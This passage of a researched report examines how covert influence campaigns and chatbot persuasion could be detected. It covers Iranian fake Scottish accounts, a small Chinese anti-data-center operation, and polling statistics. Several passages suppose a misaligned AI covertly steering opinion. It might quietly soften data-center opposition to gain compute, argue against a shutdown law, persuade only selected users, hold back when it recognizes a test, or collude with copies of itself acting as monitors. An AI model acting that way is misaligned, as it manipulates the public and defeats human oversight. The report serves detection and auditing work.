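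Other evidence makes a strong case for an Iranian network. Linvill and Warren had attributed similar accounts to Iran nine months before the war, so the silence could not have prompted the theory. Later in 2025, X began to display where accounts came from, and the accounts that UK Defence Journal had been tracking were all connected through Iran's version of the App Store and routed their traffic through servers in the Netherlands. Then, on January 8, 2026, Iran cut itself off from the internet again. UK Defence Journal reported that several supposed Scots stopped posting within hours, including one who had just announced a siege of a nonexistent "Governor General". This second silence makes coincidence a much less likely explanation.

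Accounts that keep posting through an internet blackout may still be Iranian. Iran International's *Iranian pro-government users apologize as X unmasks internet privileges* (2025) reports that the authorities had given selected supporters unrestricted connections, which might have let an operator keep posting.

All this evidence is about who ran the accounts, and none of these reports measured whether Scots changed their minds about independence. The 16-day silence was, in principle, a natural experiment on that question too, but comparing two ordinary polls would not have revealed a change smaller than about six points.

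Outages could also expose AI campaigns. A swarm that used one company's model would probably stop posting when the service went down. But so would genuine users who use the same model to write their posts, and a misaligned AI with copies in several data centers might keep posting.

### How many alarms would be right?

The base rate matters as much here as in the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 channels are covert and a detector catches 80 of them. The table uses the meaning-based detector's false positive rates from the Telegram experiment, first for the quietest campaign and then for the busier ones.

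| False positive rate | Covert channels flagged | Innocent channels flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 80 | 1,643 | 5% |
| 0.3% | 80 | 30 | 73% |

At the higher rate, publishing the list of flagged channels would mean accusing about 20 innocent channels for every covert one. Even at the lower rate, more than a quarter of the channels on the list would be innocent.

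Investigators can improve a poor list by adding a different kind of evidence. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often covert channels show the sign ÷ how often innocent ones do)

A random channel has odds of 1 to 99 of being covert. A flag from the weaker detector multiplies those odds by 80/16.6, or 4.8, which gives the 5% probability in the table. Suppose the channel also fell silent during an outage in the suspected operator's country, as 60% of covert channels and 2% of innocent ones did. That multiplies the odds by another 30 and raises the probability that the channel is covert to about 59%.

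Multiplying the two figures works only if the two signs are independent among innocent channels. A sincere blogger in Tehran might trigger the detector by repeating Iranian news and would also lose internet access in a blackout, so multiplying would greatly overstate the case against the blogger. Investigators need a clue that separates covert channels from sincere ones, such as a false claim to live in Glasgow.

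The same arithmetic applies to shifts in public opinion, but nobody knows the base rate. Suppose a warning system flags 80% of the shifts that covert campaigns cause and 5% of organic ones. Then 64% of its warnings will be right if campaigns cause one shift in ten, but fewer than 2% will be right if they cause one in a thousand. Two analysts who agree on all the evidence could therefore disagree about whether a campaign caused a shift, because they started with different guesses about how often campaigns do.

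## Did covert accounts drive the 2026 US backlash against data centers?

The covert accounts that investigators have found almost certainly did not drive the backlash. A Chinese operation posted against American data centers under false identities, but most of the rise in opposition came before its known posts, and those posts drew almost no response. The case is a useful test because it has both a large, well-measured shift in opinion and a proven covert campaign on the same subject.

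### How fast opinion moved

A data center is a building full of computers that run AI and other online services, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports American voters' views on building data centers in three locations. The table gives the share opposed in each.

| Location | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
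|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In the voter's local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| Near the voter's home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

A poll for the news company Heatmap shows a similar trend. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition reached about 75% in August 2026, after a 33-point swing in a year. The poll is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the firm that conducted it, Embold Research, belongs to Change Research.

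Comparing different pollsters' figures can be misleading. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center in March 2026. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found only 49% opposed. The likely reason is that 30% of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed construction, whereas Gallup asked people to choose a side. Gallup's question also mentioned AI, but Change Research tested wordings with and without AI and found little difference in local opposition. Annenberg's figure had risen to 61% by July, but comparing that with Gallup's 71% in March would make opposition appear to be falling.

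Support also depends on what pollsters tell people first. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July poll from an advocacy group, 58% said they would allow a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own power infrastructure and went through a public review. After Napolitan News Service (2026) described the simple functions of a data center to voters, 49% favored having one in their community and 40% opposed it.

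### The same people changed their minds

The best available evidence of a recent shift comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The full results, in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show that the two surveys were waves of a panel. Of the 1,320 people in the second wave, 1,241 had also answered the first.

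Among those 1,241 people, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. Fake respondents are also an unlikely explanation, because the survey company recruited members from a random sample of addresses, which keeps out AI agents that volunteer for surveys (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024, *Institutions of Democracy National Panel*).

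The correlation between people's two answers was only 0.55, so many of them probably had no settled view. Even so, a panel of this size and stability would usually detect a change of about five points, and the observed change was more than twice as large. Interviewing the same people twice could have caused some of the change. The figure in Heatmap's polls rose only from 71% to about 75% between May and August, though those polls began later and the figure had less room to rise.

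The survey found little change in views of AI in general. The share of panel members who expected AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, which is within sampling error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1. Annenberg describes both shares as unchanged, but the interval is wide enough that the second could have risen by several points.

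The November elections provided a check on public opinion that fake survey respondents could not affect. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) puts the combined vote against data centers at 77%.

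Towns that hold such votes are not typical, because their residents usually have a project to object to, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of these measures. But an NBC exit poll found almost the same figure, with 76% of voters opposed to a new data center in their community.

### The Chinese accounts

OpenAI named the covert campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" in its June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking ChatGPT for English comments, which accounts posing as Americans then posted on X. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also asked for insults aimed at Chinese dissidents abroad, some of which ChatGPT refused to write.

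The posts were mainly about capacity auctions, an obscure process in which grid operators pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. They argued that data centers were pushing up these payments and that ordinary households would bear the cost. They linked to real news stories, and some included AI-generated cartoons of data center owners getting rich. A fact-checker would have found little to correct, because the auction price had reached its legal maximum.

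On August 27, nearly three months after OpenAI, X disclosed what appears to be the same campaign. It said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy policy. X did not describe what the other 99.9% were doing. Some coverage blurred the distinction between the two groups. In *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, Berrien put the 200,000 accounts in the opening sentence and called the data center accounts the core of the effort.

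Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had traced the fake Scottish accounts to Iran, then searched for the posts using "capacityauction," a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He could do this because Clemson keeps data from accounts that X has suspended. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, and each had posted only two or three times before X suspended it.

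Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts about data centers. That goes slightly further than his evidence, since a post that got no response may still have had readers. He also searched for only one hashtag, while OpenAI lists others, so he probably missed some of what the 200 accounts wrote. X's announcement exposing the campaign had 3.2 million views, so far more Americans learned of the campaign from X than could have come across the posts themselves.

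### Timing, reach and who changed their minds

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the campaign drove the backlash. In Change Research's polls, local opposition rose by 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026, and 26 of those points came by early December, before any of the posts Linvill found. The 12-point rise that Annenberg measured came after the posts, but they were already at least two weeks old when Annenberg's first wave began. They could explain that rise only if their effect grew over the following months, and in experiments the effects of persuasion usually fade.

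The campaign was also far too small to have driven the backlash. If all 200 accounts had posted three times, each post had reached 1,000 real Americans, and nobody had seen more than one, the campaign would have reached 600,000 people, or 0.25% of roughly 240 million adult citizens. These assumptions are generous for accounts with almost no audience. Even if the campaign had turned every one of those people from a supporter into an opponent, opposition would have risen by only 0.25 percentage points. The actual rise between Annenberg's survey waves was almost 50 times as large.

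A message can spread beyond the accounts that post it, as when ordinary Americans retweeted Russian posts in 2016. For the data center messages to spread this way, readers would have had to repost or quote them, but OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread outside the operation.

The last comparison is between the people a campaign could reach and the people who changed their minds. The table shows opposition to local data centers in Annenberg's two waves.

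| Group | February–March | June–July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | +12 |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | +2 |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Aged 18–29 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Aged 30–49 | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| Aged 50–64 | 45% | 58% | +13 |
| Aged 65 and over | 41% | 57% | +16 |

Most of the differences between groups are small enough to be chance, and the survey included only about 160 independents. Other polls also differ on which party moved more. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a Politico poll in which opposition grew faster among Democrats. Still, people over 65, who use X less than younger adults do, moved at least as much as everyone else, which would be surprising if posts on X were the cause. That fits better with causes that reach all ages, such as television news, electricity bills and nearby construction.

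### The wider case for foreign influence

Besides these 200 accounts, those who suspect foreign influence point to China's obvious motive to slow a rival's AI industry. They also cite a 2022 case in which a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked a planned rare earths plant in Texas that would have competed with Chinese suppliers. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) describes a letter in which the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns. The letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but the size of that effect isn't evidence of where the opposition came from.

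Industry groups have collected more examples of foreign accounts, some with a real audience. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* mentions "Indiana Life," a Facebook account run from Bangladesh that has 44,000 followers and repeatedly posts against data centers. This account is more worrying than anything in Data Center Bandwagon. But even if every follower lived in Indiana, they would make up less than 1% of the state's adults, and the people running the account may just want advertising money. The groups admit they can't say how many posts come from China or its proxies.

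State media may also have contributed to the backlash. Alethea, a threat intelligence company, found that Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets and accounts had promoted stories about it. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) found that nearly all of these examples translated, reposted or commented on the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure any impact. Americans worried about data centers are much more likely to have seen the original PBS footage than a pro-Russian account's copy of it.

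The most serious allegation is that China secretly pays American activists. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story, examines several versions of it. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money." Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a huge data center in Utah, said his staff had used IP addresses to find two Chinese "cells" there. He named a nonprofit and a political consultancy, and both denied the accusation. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, according to Richards, and now faces a defamation suit.

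NPR found that the nonprofit's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, similar to the previous decade. This makes a long-running subsidy unlikely, but a payment in 2026, when the dispute took place, is still possible. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out quiet payments to influencers either, though he saw no need for them when so many real people already objected.

Some foreign money has probably reached opponents of data centers. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, describes a billionaire aligned with China's Communist Party who funds small left-wing groups in the US. These groups have lately paid more attention to data centers and, alongside many angry residents, have helped block them in one or two places. Masley has little sympathy for the backlash but still thinks the effect has been negligible. By August, the movement had won restrictions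 in more than 530 counties and towns, so one or two blocked projects are a tiny part of it.

Many of those who make these claims would gain if the public believed them. OpenAI needs data centers, Elon Musk, who owns X, needs them for his AI businesses, and O'Leary is trying to build one. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a technology company with a stake in the issue. These interests are a good reason to want independent access to the data, but they don't justify rejecting OpenAI's main finding, because a company that wanted to discredit the backlash would be unlikely to report that the Chinese campaign had failed.

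### The case for local causes

American voters had been raising concerns about data centers' energy use for months before Chinese operators repeated those concerns in covert posts. When Change Research asked voters for their thoughts on data centers in March 2025, nearly a third of those who gave a substantive answer raised energy demand, and several named projects in their own area, such as Elon Musk's supercomputer in Memphis. By December, 88% were at least somewhat concerned about the effect on energy prices.

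Electricity prices are probably not the whole explanation. In Gallup's April survey, opponents gave their reasons in their own words:

- Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy.
- About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or a better use for the land.
- A similar share mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills.
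- Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise.

The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a Harvard poll in which many Americans cared more about what a data center would do to life in their community than about their power bills. This is further evidence that the covert campaign was not driving opinion, because the campaign concentrated on electricity costs, which should then have dominated the answers.

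Researchers disagree about how much the backlash is about AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The results suggest that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry. Yet in Annenberg's panel, opposition to data centers jumped while views of AI stayed about the same, and heavy users of AI were as opposed as light users. Both findings could be right if many people already distrusted the AI industry and a nearby project gave them a way to act on that distrust.

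Open political activity also contributed to the backlash. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that candidates in both parties ran advertisements against data centers. These advertisements, news coverage and public meetings reached far more people than the fake accounts did, and the people behind them used their own names.

This evidence doesn't show how much each local cause contributed, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones. A better test would compare towns where a developer announced a project with similar towns where none did. If opposition rose much more in the first group soon after the announcements, nearby projects would be a major cause.

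### Why a better campaign might look different

This evidence rules out Data Center Bandwagon as a major cause of the backlash, though some other campaign that nobody has found could still have made a small contribution.

Data Center Bandwagon is also a poor guide to what a capable operator could do, because only its mistakes exposed it. The operators used an American company's chatbot to attack American AI, although OpenAI says Chinese operations of this kind usually favor open-weight models. Their accounts shared an odd hashtag and stopped after a few posts.

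The operators knew how to run a better campaign. In one of their work reports, they planned to build believable Facebook personas around daily life, test different topics and audiences, buy advertisements and keep backup accounts. This plan is much like what an AI swarm would do. The operators lacked the ability to carry it out, but AI agents are getting better at this kind of sustained work.

A capable operator might also ignore national opinion, since local officials and voters decide most of these disputes. Piqua, Ohio, where residents recalled their mayor and two commissioners for backing a Meta data center, has 20,000 people. A few dozen long-running personas in the local Facebook groups of a city that size could reach a large share of its voters. A national survey of 1,320 people would probably not include any of those voters.

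A misaligned AI would be more likely to promote data centers than oppose them, because it would probably seek more computing power. It might try to soften opposition in a few towns with suitable land and electricity. When national opposition was rising by 12 points in four months, a campaign that held the rise to 11 would have been undetectable. The 2026 polls are still a useful baseline for detecting such a campaign later.

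## Could anyone detect persuasion inside private chatbot conversations?

Outsiders can detect an abrupt change in a chatbot's political answers by asking it the same questions every day. They would probably miss a chatbot that tried to persuade only selected users, and they can't tell from its answers alone whether anyone's opinion changed. The companies that run the chatbots have the most useful records, but there are far too many conversations for people to read.

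### Why an assistant leaves so little evidence

A network of fake accounts has to find an audience in public, where each step can expose it. A popular assistant already has an audience, and normally only the user and the provider can see a conversation. If an assistant told a million people that a shutdown law would close hospitals, no shared link, hashtag or posting time would connect those conversations. Users who repeated the argument would do so sincerely and in their own words.

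OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that the number of people may be lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

Users may also be less guarded with a chatbot than with a person. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which people resisted opposing views less when a chatbot presented them, because they considered the chatbot less biased and less intent on persuading them.

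### Different causes can produce the same answer

Suppose an assistant explains the shutdown law but leaves out the best argument for it. The company might have instructed it to do this, which would be deliberate persuasion. Training might have given it an unintended bias, for example because the people who rated its answers disliked that argument. Or the model might be misaligned and trying to prevent a law that could shut it down.

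*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) notes that outsiders usually can't tell whether a political answer comes from training, standing instructions or a filter added later. The wording could be identical in each case. To establish a motive, investigators would need other evidence, such as internal documents, the instructions themselves or tests of what the model does when its interests change.

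### Biased assistants that people considered balanced

The best evidence that people can absorb a bias without noticing comes from writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and these affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

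Several of the same researchers ran two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group received autocomplete suggestions in favor of testing, another read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and a control group had no help. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of the scale's length, which is similar to the effect of the openly persuasive chatbots described earlier. They also had a stronger effect than the list. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

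In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who had AI help again moved toward the position its suggestions favored, while the control group's didn't. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so most of the shift may have faded within weeks, as happened in other persuasion experiments.

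*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why people don't notice persuasion. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the biased assistant chose which ideas they saw.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan chatbots changed people's policy opinions and how they divided a budget, sometimes against their own party's position. Recognizing the bias did little to protect people from it. The chatbots differed mainly in framing, such as whether they presented an issue as a matter of security or fairness.

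Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before such conversations helped. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warnings of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. The difference may arise because people can recognize and reject an opponent's argument, whereas an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of their own sentence.

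Assistants can also change opinions when nobody has told them to. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) recruited 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six ordinary chatbots, either about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy thought the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, questioned experts and debated the same proposals. This suggests that much of the influence was healthy, so a detector that flagged every chatbot that changes minds would also flag useful ones.

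### Seven weeks of an algorithmic feed

A social media feed is a useful comparison because it also influences people through choices they can't see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to a chronological feed or to one that X's algorithm selected and ordered. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

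Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, positively.

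Across all questions on policy and current events, opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, though party loyalties didn't change. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a chatbot's hidden persuasion moved opinions by only 0.034. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different opinions. But a feed can influence its users every time they open it, while Kalla's chatbot could do so only when its subject came up.

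Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on people's opinions. They had started following conservative activists while using it, and they kept following them afterwards. If a company removed a bias from its chatbot, users' opinions might likewise not change back.

The experiment doesn't show that X intended to move opinion. An earlier study found that the platform's algorithm favored right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The effect might differ for most X users, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed.

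### How users caught Grok

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) quotes Grok's statement that it was "instructed by my creators" to accept the claim as real. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but its developer, xAI, then acknowledged that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

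Users noticed within a day because the remarks were off topic and appeared in public, where people could compare them. If the change had only made Grok's answers about South Africa in private chats slightly more favorable to the claim, it might have lasted much longer.

### Where investigators could look

| Method | What it needs | Who controls the data | What could mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
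| Repeated tests of a model's stance | Fixed questions and regular access to the product | Whoever runs the tests | Random variation, question order, answers that depend on the user |
| Review by the provider | Conversation logs and a way to assess them | The company | Changes in what users ask, errors by the reviewer, the company's own interests |
| Donated chat logs | Volunteers, preferably ones who also answer surveys | The users and the researchers they trust | Unusual volunteers, deleted chats, assistants that echo their users |
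| Panels before and after an update | A large panel and the date each member got the update | Pollsters have the opinions and the company has the dates | Differences between the users of each assistant, other news |

### Asking the same questions every day

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows that one person can track chatbots' political judgments without a company's help. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five versions of Mistral, Gemini and Claude to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 imaginary reforms. Vasilyev ran each test twice a day through the ordinary chat interface, starting a new chat each time. Two versions rating the same action on the same day disagreed only about 4% of the time on whether it had helped or harmed the country.

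The answers were steady enough to reveal three changes:

- Mistral moved the account to a new interface on September 27. The chatbot's average confidence in its ratings of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, though the main visible sign was a renamed option.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date than usual for the end of its training data. On those days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less controversial.
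- On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. It normally rated at most 2.5% of actions as having no material effect, but this rose to 8% on one setting and 14% on another. The ratings were the only sign of a change, and Vasilyev couldn't find the cause.

None of these changes looks like an attempt to persuade. Regular testing can reveal a sudden change in a chatbot's judgments without revealing the reason. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) also found that several Claude and GPT models changed their answers on September 3, 2024, and the known updates didn't clearly explain why.

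Small changes are harder to interpret. Vasilyev found that a chatbot's answers differed more from one day to the next than within a day, most likely because the order of the questions changed daily. A tester who didn't know this might mistake the effect of question order for a change in the chatbot.

### An assistant that treats users differently

Tests with a single anonymous user can't show whether an assistant answers different people differently. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which the simulated user first revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk. On abortion, GPT tended to agree with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, though it didn't adopt their views, and almost never took one with other users. Grok accommodated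 only conservatives.

The newer of two Grok versions no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Its average position had not changed, so a test that gave each version a single bias score would have missed this difference.

Bias can also lie in how an assistant words its answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about subjects associated with the left and the right. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it refused to make a general attack and offered narrower criticism of certain doctrines and movements. Someone who saw only one of these answers could find it reasonable. None of the leading models scored above 47.4% on a scale where 100% means the two answers are equally balanced in tone and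 framing.

These scores are less precise than they look, because no two religions or politicians are exact equivalents. They also measure what models write, not whether readers change their minds. But the method could be useful against a misaligned AI. Testers could ask it to argue for regulating drug companies and then for regulating AI companies, and check whether the second argument was consistently weaker.

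Rare persuasion would be very hard to catch this way. If an assistant pushed its own view in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, a tester would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Timoneda's experiment averaged 250 conversations for each system on each topic, which would give a 22% chance. In 100 million such conversations with real users, the same assistant would push its view 100,000 times. A misaligned model that could recognize a test might never push its view during one.

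### Reading real conversations

The provider has the real conversations, so it doesn't have to guess which users to imitate. It could check whether an assistant keeps steering people toward one conclusion, and whether this began with a particular update. AI companies already search their logs for customers who run influence operations, and they could apply similar methods to their own products. But managers who had ordered the persuasion would have no reason to look for it or publish what they found.

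If an assistant had a billion innocent conversations a week and a monitor for covert persuasion wrongly flagged one in 1,000, investigators would receive a million false alarms every week. They couldn't check every flag, so they would have to look for patterns across many conversations.

Users can give researchers their own chat logs, so the researchers don't have to rely on the company's conclusions. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that logs reflect real use much better than controlled experiments do but aren't designed to show what caused what. If a man's chats become steadily more hostile to the shutdown law, the assistant may have persuaded him, or he may have changed his mind at work and the assistant agreed with him. Assistants often agree with their users, and research that *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes found that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost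 50% more than other people do.

Surveying the volunteers at regular intervals, as Eady and colleagues did with Twitter users, would help establish whether the chats or the change in opinion came first. But people who hand over their private chats are probably unusual, and they may delete the most revealing ones before sharing the rest.

Public posts are a poor substitute for these records. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a set of studies with 2,939 writers, examines how AI help changes readers' impressions of what a writer thinks. If many people began writing their posts with the same assistant, public debate could appear to shift even though their opinions hadn't.

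### Comparing people before and after an update

Researchers need to ask people their opinions to find out whether an assistant changed them. Suppose an update makes one assistant more critical of the shutdown law. Over the next month, support for the law falls by 3 points among that assistant's users and by 2 points among users of a rival assistant. As in the earlier example of two regions, the estimated effect is the difference, a drop of 1 point.

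Reliably detecting a shift that small, about the size Kalla found, would take a panel of roughly 31,000 people, with half using each assistant, if opinions were as stable as in the earlier panel examples. The British Election Study's panel is about that large. But if one assistant attracts more conservatives, its users may react differently to the same news. Many people also use more than one assistant.

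A staggered update would allow a better test. Mistral moved its users to the new interface in phases from September 14, 2026. Researchers could have compared Mistral users who had moved with those who hadn't if the order was effectively random, but only Mistral knew who was in each group.

Comparing assistants would reveal nothing if they all pushed opinion the same way. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six chatbots from six different companies affected people's views. People who don't use chatbots could be another comparison group, but they probably differ from users in age, education and how they follow the news.

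### Company rules and AI monitors

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the risks that would lead a company to restrict a model, differ in how they treat manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to other policies, such as its usage rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, which now covers models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs in high-stakes situations. A threshold like this is better suited to detecting large effects on individuals than a 1-point shift in opinion among hundreds of millions of users.

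The EU's AI Act can apply even when nobody intended the harm. It bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for the harm to happen, but showing that it was likely would be difficult if each person's opinion had moved only slightly.

Companies also test their models for political bias. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants, while Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. Timoneda notes that both tests use a single exchange and vary the wording of the request instead of the user's identity. They would therefore probably miss an assistant that waited until it had learned someone's politics.

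AI also does much of the assessment. Phan and colleagues trained a small model to treat the two sides more evenly, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to score its answers during training and GPT-5.5 to grade the final result. The model's score for balanced tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. But GPT-5.5 is itself unbalanced by this measure, scoring only 38%. Other AI judges differed on how much imbalance counts as bias but ranked the models in the same order. This agreement is only partly reassuring because models trained on similar data may share the same errors, as Vasilyev notes.

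A misaligned model would be an especially poor monitor of its own copies, because the copies might share its aim. Using monitors from several developers would reduce this risk, and people could check a sample of the verdicts, as they did in Timoneda's study. Auditors could also plant deliberately biased conversations among the real ones and count how many the monitor caught, much as Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns among real Telegram channels. But this would test the monitor only on kinds of persuasion the auditors had thought of.

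## How much must opinion shift before a warning appears?

If opinion moved steadily by half a point a month, monthly polls of 1,000 people would take about nine months to reveal the trend, and opinion would have moved 4.5 points by then. Recognizing the movement as unusual could take longer, and no shift is large enough to prove by itself that a covert campaign caused it. Many elections are decided by less than a point, so a campaign could change the result before any survey revealed the shift.

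### Three thresholds

Before analysts can use a survey to warn of a campaign, they have to show that opinion moved, that the movement is unusual, and that the campaign caused it, each of which needs different evidence.

Suppose support for the shutdown law falls from 50% to 43% in six months. Two polls of 1,000 people each would probably detect this 7-point drop, since it exceeds the 6.3-point minimum for separate samples.

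Whether the drop is unusual depends on how much opinion on similar questions normally moves. Suppose six-month changes on such questions have had a standard deviation of 3 points when no campaign was involved. The polls add sampling error of 2.2 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 2.2²), or 3.7 points. An analyst who wanted to limit false alarms to 5% would flag only changes larger than 7.3 points, and so would not flag this one. Interviewing the entire country would lower the threshold only to 5.9 points, because it would remove the sampling error but not the normal changes in opinion.

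The size of a shift in opinion hardly affects whether analysts can attribute it to a covert campaign. Local opposition to data centers rose by 39 points in about a year, and the known covert accounts contributed almost nothing to the rise. But an analyst who knew exactly who had seen a campaign could sometimes link it to a shift too small for any national poll to show.

### A slow trend in monthly polls

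A covert campaign would probably move opinion gradually, so comparing two polls wastes the information in the ones between them. A linear trend test uses them all. The analyst draws the straight line that best fits the monthly results and asks whether its slope is further from zero than chance would explain. The standard error of the slope is

σ√(12/(k(k² − 1)))

where σ is the standard error of one poll and k is the number of monthly polls. For 1,000 people and an evenly divided public, σ is 1.58 points. After ten polls, the slope's standard error is 0.17 points a month, and the smallest slope the test would usually detect is 2.8 times that, or 0.49. A trend of half a point a month therefore needs ten polls. The tenth comes nine months after the first, when opinion has moved 4.5 points. An analyst who compared only the first and latest polls would have to wait about 13 months.

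In the state election polls that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues examined, total error was about twice what the sampling formula implies. Doubling σ raises the requirement to 16 polls, and opinion moves 7.5 points in the meantime. This may be too pessimistic, because part of the error in those polls was a bias that, if it stayed constant, would cancel out when polls are compared over time.

These figures assume that:

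- the errors in different months are independent;
- opinion would not have moved without the campaign;
- the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the trend, at the 5% significance level.

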